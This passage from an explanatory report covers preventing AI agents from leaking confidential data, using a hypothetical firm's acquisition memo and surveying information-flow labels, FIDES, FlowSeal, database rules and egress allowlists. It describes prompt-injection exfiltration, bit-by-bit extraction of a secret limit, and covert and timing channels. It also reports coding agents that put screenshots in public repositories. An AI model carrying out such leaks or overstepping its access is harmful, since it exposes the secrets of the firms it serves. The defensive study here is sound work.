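The remedy is to limit what the agent can request. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) replaces the key with permission to perform a narrowly defined action, such as one kind of web request in a fixed format. The paper describes a prototype and a plan for testing it, so its effectiveness is still unknown. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) adds a statement, signed by a person, of what the agent may do, and requires human approval for individual actions. Northgate could let its agent fetch only press templates from the document store, which would protect the memo as well as the key.

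### Separate agents for separate clients

Suppose two rival carmakers are customers of Northgate, and each has sent it confidential production plans. If one agent serves both, a fact from the first carmaker's files can appear in an email to the second. Northgate can prevent this by running a separate agent for each carmaker, with its own context, memory, files and logs. The agent that writes to the second carmaker then has none of the first carmaker's information to disclose.

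The agents can use the same underlying model as long as Northgate doesn't train it on the carmakers' files. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* proposes that a model trained on restricted documents should be available only to people who are allowed to read all of them. Under that rule, neither carmaker could use a model that Northgate had trained on both sets of plans. If a company trained a model on all its private documents, perhaps no one would be allowed to use it.

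Information can also pass between the two agents through shared resources. If both book time on the same test bench, the second carmaker's agent can find out that someone has reserved all of June. Northgate could avoid this by giving each customer fixed weeks, but the bench would then be idle more often.

### Tasks that need the secret

An agent cannot do some work without the secret. Suppose Northgate had not yet agreed a price for Halden AS, and its agent, authorized to pay up to $430 million, was negotiating with the owners. The agent has to use that limit to decide whether to accept an offer, so its replies will reveal something about the limit. If it refuses to pay $440 million, for example, the owners can infer that the limit is probably lower.

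Northgate could store the limit in a separate program that answers "accept" or "refuse" when the agent submits a price. The agent would never receive the number, but each answer would reveal up to one bit of information about it. If the limit could be any whole number of millions from 400 to 463, an attacker who controlled the agent could identify it among the 64 possibilities with six well-chosen prices. Northgate could slow the leak by allowing only one price a day or having a person approve each one, but neither measure would stop it.

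An agent that summarises the memo for the board must read all of it. The firm then has to control where the summary can go, or attach labels that follow the data after the agent has read it.

### Clues in data that nobody labelled

Removing the memo leaves other traces of the deal. The finance director's calendar may show three trips to Norway, and the accounts may include an invoice from a law firm in Oslo and a large purchase of Norwegian kroner. Nobody labelled these records confidential, but an agent that reads them together could infer much of what the memo contains. Its context would still depend on the secret, so the guarantee would not apply.

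Microsoft sells controls that stop Copilot from using content that matches a firm's DLP rules. IDM's *Copilot Gets Sensitive Data Guardrails in Purview* notes that these rules cannot catch sensitive data that nobody has labelled. In Help Net Security's *What to do first when you get 90 days* (2026), Kelly Herrell, chief executive of the data-security company Nol8, says the records that most surprise firms are support tickets. A single ticket may contain a working credential, a customer's account details and a description of how the last incident happened. Collecting such material used to take a person time and knowledge, which Herrell argues acted as a security control, but an agent can do it almost instantly.

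Lahjouji and Colaco found that such inference is among the risks that existing privacy controls for agents cover least.

A firm can reduce the problem by starting with an empty context for the agent and adding only what the task needs. Someone at Northgate can check the three fields for a hotel booking in a few seconds, but nobody can check ten years of tickets for clues about Cormorant.

### Wide permissions and a faulty rule

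Retrieval checks protect information only as well as the permissions they enforce. John describes companies in which employees can read far more than anyone intended, through sites shared with all staff, public links and groups that nobody has reviewed for years. Microsoft calls this oversharing one of the most common risks when a company introduces Copilot. According to IDM, a Gartner survey found that oversharing had led 40% of organisations to delay Copilot by three months or more. If Northgate's deal folder is open to all staff by mistake, a permission check that works correctly will still give the memo to any employee's agent.

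The software that enforces a rule can also fail. From at least 21 January 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders because of a fault, although companies had set policies to exclude them. The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* reports that Microsoft issued its first alert on 3 February and began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the problem. On 19 February, the fix had still not reached all customers.

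In a statement published in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft said the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". This is plausible, since the users had written the emails themselves. Microsoft did not answer The Stack's questions about whether Copilot had sent data outside organisations or across boundaries within them.

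Even if no unauthorised person learned anything, the fault put text into Copilot's context that the policies were meant to keep out. A user could have pasted a summary into an email to an outsider without realising that part of it came from a confidential draft. For about four weeks, companies that relied on the rule lacked the protection they thought they had. Tony Redmond, who writes about Microsoft's office software, told The Stack that the fault does not discredit labels or DLP policies. Even if the design is sound, a firm still has to test whether the software follows it.

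### Is it a game of Whac-a-Mole?

Michael Bargury, the technology chief of the agent-security company Zenity, doubts that firms can keep sensitive data away from agents. According to People Matters, he compared the attempt to "Whac-a-Mole" because agents act for users, work on their computers and find data that nobody explicitly gave them. He said that permission systems rely on people giving up when information is hard to find, whereas agents don't get tired or frustrated. He recommends assuming that agents will find sensitive data, and focusing on detecting when they do and responding quickly.

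Zenity sells tools for monitoring agents, so Bargury has an interest in this conclusion, but the evidence on oversharing and the findings in *GapLeak* support his description of the problem. His description fits best where an agent runs under an employee's account and can open everything the employee can, and less well where an agent has its own account and starts with no access. Northgate has few routes to close when an agent has only a date, a guest list and a broker for one booking service.

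The main objection to relying on detection is that it usually comes after the disclosure. IT Brew reports that the Cloud Security Alliance concluded from its survey that firms mostly use DLP to detect incidents and investigate them afterwards, not to prevent them. Only 29% of respondents could routinely produce a report of how often employees had sent sensitive data to AI tools in the past 30 days. The other firms would find it hard to react quickly.

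Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* shows how a disclosure can escape notice. According to the security company Glow, programming agents were trying to show reviewers pictures of their changes but had no way to attach images in private code repositories, so they put the images in public ones. In 93% of cases, the public repository was under the developer's own account, where the company was less likely to look than under its own.

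Detection can come in time if it responds when the agent opens a secret file, instead of when the agent produces output. Northgate could stop the agent as soon as it opened the memo, before it sent another message. The alarm would be a late form of access control, and it would protect only the files that Northgate had thought to watch.

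## Can an agent read secrets and still be prevented from leaking them?

Northgate's agent has to read the Cormorant memo to summarise it for the board, and it may have to write to the hotel the same afternoon. The firm needs a way to allow the memo's contents in the board summary but keep them out of the message to the hotel.

Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can run someone else's program on private data and be sure that it leaks nothing to third parties. The program might write to storage that another program reads later, or hide information in a legitimate output, such as the bill for its services. It might also use a covert channel, a feature of the system that nobody designed to carry information. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, lists the computer's workload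 and power consumption as examples. For Northgate's agent, the equivalents are a shared folder, the booking email, and the minute at which it sends that email.

Lampson thought designers would have to list every such channel and block each one. He doubted that any rigorous method could find them all, even in a moderately complex system.

### Labels that follow the data

In 1976, Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, set out a way to control the channels that designers do know about. Every piece of data has a label, and the labels form a lattice. In a lattice, any two labels a and b have a join, written a ⊔ b, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. Anything derived from several sources receives the join of their labels:

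label(result) = label(source 1) ⊔ label(source 2) ⊔ …

The result may go only to a destination whose own label is at least as strict.

A label can be a list of the people who may read the data. The join of two labels is then the list of people who appear on both. Suppose the head of communications, the finance director and the board may read the memo, while the head of communications and the hotel's events manager may read the hotel correspondence. Then only the head of communications may read a text that draws on both.

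Denning and Denning, in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, used the lattice to check programs before they run. Their method can prove that a program's public results do not depend on its confidential input. Neither their method nor Le Guernic and colleagues' monitor works on a language model. Agent systems therefore track labels while the agent runs, and usually treat everything the model writes as derived from its whole context.

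At Northgate, this would work as follows:

1. The agent receives its task, which is public, so its context starts with a public label.
2. It opens the memo. The context now has the memo's label.
3. The model writes an email to the hotel. Because the memo was in the context, the email inherits its label.
4. Before the email leaves, an ordinary program compares the recipients with the list of permitted readers. The events manager is not on the list, so the program refuses to send it.

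The program would block the email about a Norwegian sensor manufacturer, a French translation of it, an encrypted copy, and even "Please confirm the booking". It never examines the wording, so rewording a message makes no difference. For the same reason, it would allow a summary addressed to the board.

A filter checks the words in a message but not where they came from, so no filter could distinguish between the two agents that answered "No" to the journalist. A label check can distinguish between them because only one had opened the memo. Although each of the three emails to the events agency seemed harmless alone, a label check would also stop them, because the agent had taken all three details from the memo.

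A label check's refusals also reveal less than a keyword filter's. An outsider could find the code name Cormorant by noticing which seabird the keyword filter blocked. A label check would refuse all ten emails or none of them, depending on which files the agent had opened.

### When nothing can leave

The drawback of this rule is that labels spread. Once the agent has read the memo, it can't tell the hotel anything for the rest of the session. If it saves notes for next week, the notes must keep the label, which then applies to next week's context too. Each confidential file with a different list of readers can shorten the list of people allowed to read the agent's output, until nobody is left on it.

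FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, reduces the problem by hiding data from the model until the model needs it. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, and FIDES then fills in the contents. This resembles the placeholders that OVHcloud uses, but each variable also has a label, which FIDES checks before any data leaves the system.

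Suppose the head of communications asks the agent to send the memo to the board and then confirm the hotel booking. The model receives only a name for the memo, such as "#read_file_0", and puts that name in the email to the board. FIDES checks that the board may read the memo, inserts the text and sends the email. The memo never entered the model's context, so the agent can still write to the hotel.

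If the board wants a summary, a second model with no tools reads the variable and writes one. FIDES stores the summary in a new variable with the same label.

When the agent's next step depends on the hidden text, the agent can ask the second model a question with a restricted answer format, such as yes or no. The software prevents the second model from producing anything else. The answer's label records its format and its permitted readers, so a firm can write a rule that releases a yes-or-no answer but not a sentence.

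FIDES also labels data as trusted or untrusted, and Costa and colleagues combine two rules. The first allows an action with consequences, such as a bank transfer, only if no untrusted text influenced the decision. The second allows a message only if all its recipients are allowed to read its contents. The second rule alone would not stop an attacker from making the agent send emails, but it would limit who could receive the memo.

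They tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks in four simulated workplaces. With GPT-4o and no label checks, attackers succeeded 152 times against a basic agent and 21 times against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. (AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted three successes against FIDES, which the researchers rejected after reading the records. In some such cases the checks had already blocked the action, and in others the rules allowed it.)

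The checks made both agents less useful. The table shows the share of tasks each completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75% | 70% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 37% | 73% | 37.5% | 20% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59% | 41% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

On average, the checks cut the basic agent's completion rate from 84% to 42%, and FIDES reached 50%. Part of the remaining gap arose because GPT-4o often confused variable names. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model from 2024, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and its average lead over the basic agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Current models would probably do better. But other failures were deliberate, such as refusing to make a payment based on instructions in an untrusted file, and a better model should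 not change those.

These results are better evidence about prompt injection than about protecting secrets like the memo, because in the tests FIDES hid data only when the data was untrusted, not when it was confidential. The tested version also left out the restricted answer formats.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues described in 2025, has a similar design. According to Costa and colleagues, it writes its plan as program code and borrows the idea of a separate model for untrusted data. Writing the plan as code helps with labels because an ordinary program can follow each value from line to line. If line 1 reads the memo and line 2 emails a fixed sentence to the hotel, the sentence does not need the memo's label.

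Another approach is to work out which parts of the context affected an answer. Costa and colleagues cite a method that finds the most important messages and generates the answer again from those alone, so the new answer needs only their labels. However, if the secret influences which messages are kept, the choice may reveal something about it.

### A second model at the exit

FlowSeal, which Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, describe, accepts that labels will spread and adds a way to release harmless messages. The owner of the data first registers the sensitive records. When the agent reads one, FlowSeal marks the context, and from then on it intercepts every attempt to write or share something. A message with content c may go to a destination d only if

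label(c) ⊑ label(d), or declassify(c, d) = SAFE.

The symbol ⊑ means "is no stricter than". The function declassify is a separate language model that receives the protected records and the proposed message and outputs SAFE or BLOCKED. It does not receive the conversation, so a persuasive outsider cannot address it directly but may influence the message it checks.

Shim and colleagues prove that no message derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient unless this checker wrongly returns SAFE. The proof is sound, but it leaves the hardest decision to a semantic filter.

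In tests of eight ways to persuade an agent to disclose private facts, an agent protected by FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items. In the case the paper highlights, where an outsider presents a request as joint work on a shared document, leaks fell from 52.2% with an earlier defence to 0.5% with FlowSeal. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks with FlowSeal, compared with 75.9% for the best of the five other defences.

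They also replaced the checker with a fixed answer to see how much depended on it.

| Checker | Items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always answers BLOCKED | 1.3% | 0% |
| Always answers SAFE | 24.9% | 79.4% |

The middle row shows the worst case of label spread. The agent could not complete any task because no recipient had prior authorisation and the owners ignored requests for it. The leak rate in that row should have been no higher than in the first, which suggests that differences of about one percentage point mean little here.

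When Shim and colleagues removed the agent's instructions on how to cooperate with FlowSeal, the leak rate rose from 0.5% to 8.8%. One likely reason is that the agent then submitted more messages containing secrets, and the checker missed some of them. Shim and colleagues still call the instructions "not security-critical", because the interceptor works without them.

The checker's main weakness is that it can miss a sensitive value the agent has reworded or placed inside a longer sentence. It also sometimes blocks a harmless message that only mentions a protected record by name. FlowSeal adds $0.017 to the cost of each run and increases running time by 37%, from 5.44 to 7.45 seconds. The extra time comes from the agent rewriting and resubmitting blocked messages, and the checker can make a mistake on each new version.

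FlowSeal was also too restrictive when sharing was allowed. In tests where the owner would have consented, the agent delivered the requested records only 32.7% of the time, compared with 61% to 86% for four other defences. The agent often failed to ask for consent.

In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the leak rate was 34.7% under another defence and zero under FlowSeal. However, the researchers counted only facts that appeared word for word, so they would have missed the checker's typical error. They exclude prompt injection, compromised tools and side channels from all their claims.

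Their paper also wrongly claims that the language model enforces all the policies of FIDES, its closest rival. In FIDES, as Costa and colleagues describe it, an ordinary program checks the labels before each tool call.

### Rules inside the database

Labels on whole files are too coarse for some purposes. Northgate might let its agent publish a total based on confidential figures but not the figures themselves. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) proposes that the database enforce such rules, so that they apply to any query an agent writes.

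The FlowGuard system relies on provenance, a record of which rows contributed to each result. If a total adds up deals d₁, d₂ and d₃, its provenance is d₁ + d₂ + d₃. Multiplication shows that the query combined rows from two tables. For example, a₁ × b₁ + a₁ × b₂ means that the query matched row a₁ with both b₁ and b₂ and added the results. A database may rearrange this as a₁ × (b₁ + b₂) to save time. A rule that counted row symbols would give four for the first form and three for the second, so FlowGuard always applies its rules to the first, expanded form.

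A rule might require every published figure to draw on at least three people. FlowGuard adds the necessary count to the agent's query and removes any row that fails. This avoids storing the full provenance, which would slow the database considerably.

*Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) extends the method to five widely used database systems and reports an average overhead of about 0%. One test used 1,000 updates, 30% of which broke a rule about the order of steps in a business process. The program, Passant, stopped every forbidden update and allowed every permitted one. GPT-5.2 did the same but took about 100 times as long.

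Neither paper measures leaks or the share of tasks that agents complete. In both, the rules apply to one query at a time, so the investor's subtraction attack could still work. If Northgate had five acquisitions planned, four of them outside Scandinavia, the investor could subtract the total for those four from the total for all five to get the price of Halden AS, even if every total had to cover at least three acquisitions. Summers and colleagues identify sequences of queries as an open problem.

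The database also can't track data once the agent has it. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) points out that agents move results into Python programs, files, prompts and outside services, and argues that the same rule should apply in all of them. Operating systems can track bytes as they move between files, but they can't detect that a sentence summarises a table. The paper proposes passing labels along with the data at each transfer, such as a tool call, file write or network request.

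### Limiting where messages can go

Egress control restricts the outside addresses or people an agent can contact. Northgate could allow its agent to contact only the hotel and the caterer. A leak to any other server would then fail, even if the labels were wrong and the checker had returned SAFE.

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) ran a web-browsing agent 480 times under prompt injection and recorded its network traffic. The agent used a single small model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. In 95% of the successful leaks, the agent's final reply looked harmless, so a check on the reply would have found nothing.

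They then compared defences in sets of 30 runs. Data leaked in every run without a defence, and in 57% to 100% of runs with a warning in the prompt, depending on the warning. A list of permitted domains reduced this to zero. The list does not depend on the model following instructions, because a program checks each address the agent requests.

A keyword filter and an entropy filter also let nothing through, but this is weak evidence for pattern matching. The agent tried to send data in only seven of the 30 runs with the keyword filter and in none of the runs with the entropy filter. A filter that misses a third of leaks could still block all seven attempts. The attacks were also simple and did not adapt to the defences, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge.

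A list of permitted addresses controls who can receive a message, but not what the message reveals. The hotel is on Northgate's list, so the email about the Norwegian sensor manufacturer would still arrive. A permitted site may also have public areas. For example, a list that allowed a whole code-repository service would not have stopped the agents that exposed 13,000 screenshots. Northgate would have to permit individual repositories or accounts, and also check the labels.

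### What labels miss

FIDES guarantees only explicit secrecy, so an outsider can still learn something from what the agent chooses to do.

Suppose FIDES holds two public texts in variables, "Please confirm the booking" and "Please cancel the booking". The agent reads the memo, finds that the announcement has moved to April, and sends the second text. The rule on recipients checks the text's label, which is public, so it allows the message. The hotel learns that the plans have changed. Each choice reveals at most one bit, but ten choices could be enough to identify Halden AS.

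The rule on trusted actions makes this harder to exploit, because an attacker's text should not be able to influence which message the agent sends. But the agent can still leak secrets in the course of ordinary work.

Covert channels remain open too. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with few drawbacks, but that closing covert ones seemed to require an unreasonable loss of performance. To remove timing signals, the system would have to show each program a virtual clock that depends only on that program's own activity. Even this might fail, because people have their own clocks. The hotel's events manager, for example, can see when an email arrives, regardless of the time on the agent's virtual clock.

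Wrong labels are probably a more common failure. Costa and colleagues suggest taking an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients. If a director mentions the price of Halden AS in an email to the hotel by mistake, the system will label the price as readable by the hotel. If an employee retypes part of the memo into a document for all suppliers, the new document gets the label of its folder, because the copying happened outside the system. FlowSeal marks the context only when the agent reads a record that someone has registered, and the finance director's trips to Norway are unlikely to be registered.

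The AgentDojo tests could not reveal this weakness. The benchmark has no labels, so the researchers labelled every field that one of the attacks used as untrusted. A real firm can't choose its labels this way because it doesn't know which fields future attacks will use.

### Deciding what to release

Even if the labels work well, the hotel still needs the date from the memo, so a person or program has to declassify it. In some releases, software restricts the answer to a fixed set of options, which firmly limits how many bits the answer can reveal.

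| What the hotel receives | What the limit depends on | Most it can reveal about the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no to one approved question | Software that enforces the format | 1 bit |
| One date in March | Software that enforces the format | 5 bits |
| A number of guests from 1 to 500 | Software that enforces the format | 9 bits |
| A sentence that an employee has approved | The employee's judgement | No useful limit |
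| A sentence that a checking model has passed | The model's judgement | No useful limit |

The limits add up, so a date and a number of guests can together reveal up to 14 bits. Northgate therefore has to limit the number of answers as well as their format, and fix when each one is sent. It should also choose the questions in advance, so that an attacker can't use them to extract a secret one bit at a time.

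Even a bounded release requires Northgate to judge whether the hotel may know the date. But the firm makes that decision once, before the agent runs, and no clever wording can change it later.

A press invitation needs sentences, not just the dates and numbers of a booking form, so a person or a model has to judge each text. A careful employee would notice that "Norwegian sensor manufacturer" gives the deal away, but she might miss it after approving fifty harmless messages in a row. Costa and colleagues warn of such confirmation fatigue, and Lan and colleagues add that users often can't tell whether a technical-looking request is legitimate.

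Labels make this work easier by reducing the number of messages to judge. In the earlier example, a filter inspected a million messages to find 100 leaks. Suppose the agent wrote only 10,000 of those messages after reading something confidential, and all 100 leaks were among them. A judge as accurate as the one El Yagoubi and colleagues tested would then raise about 475 false alarms instead of 48,000. A small team could review that many, but any leak the judge passed as safe would still get out.
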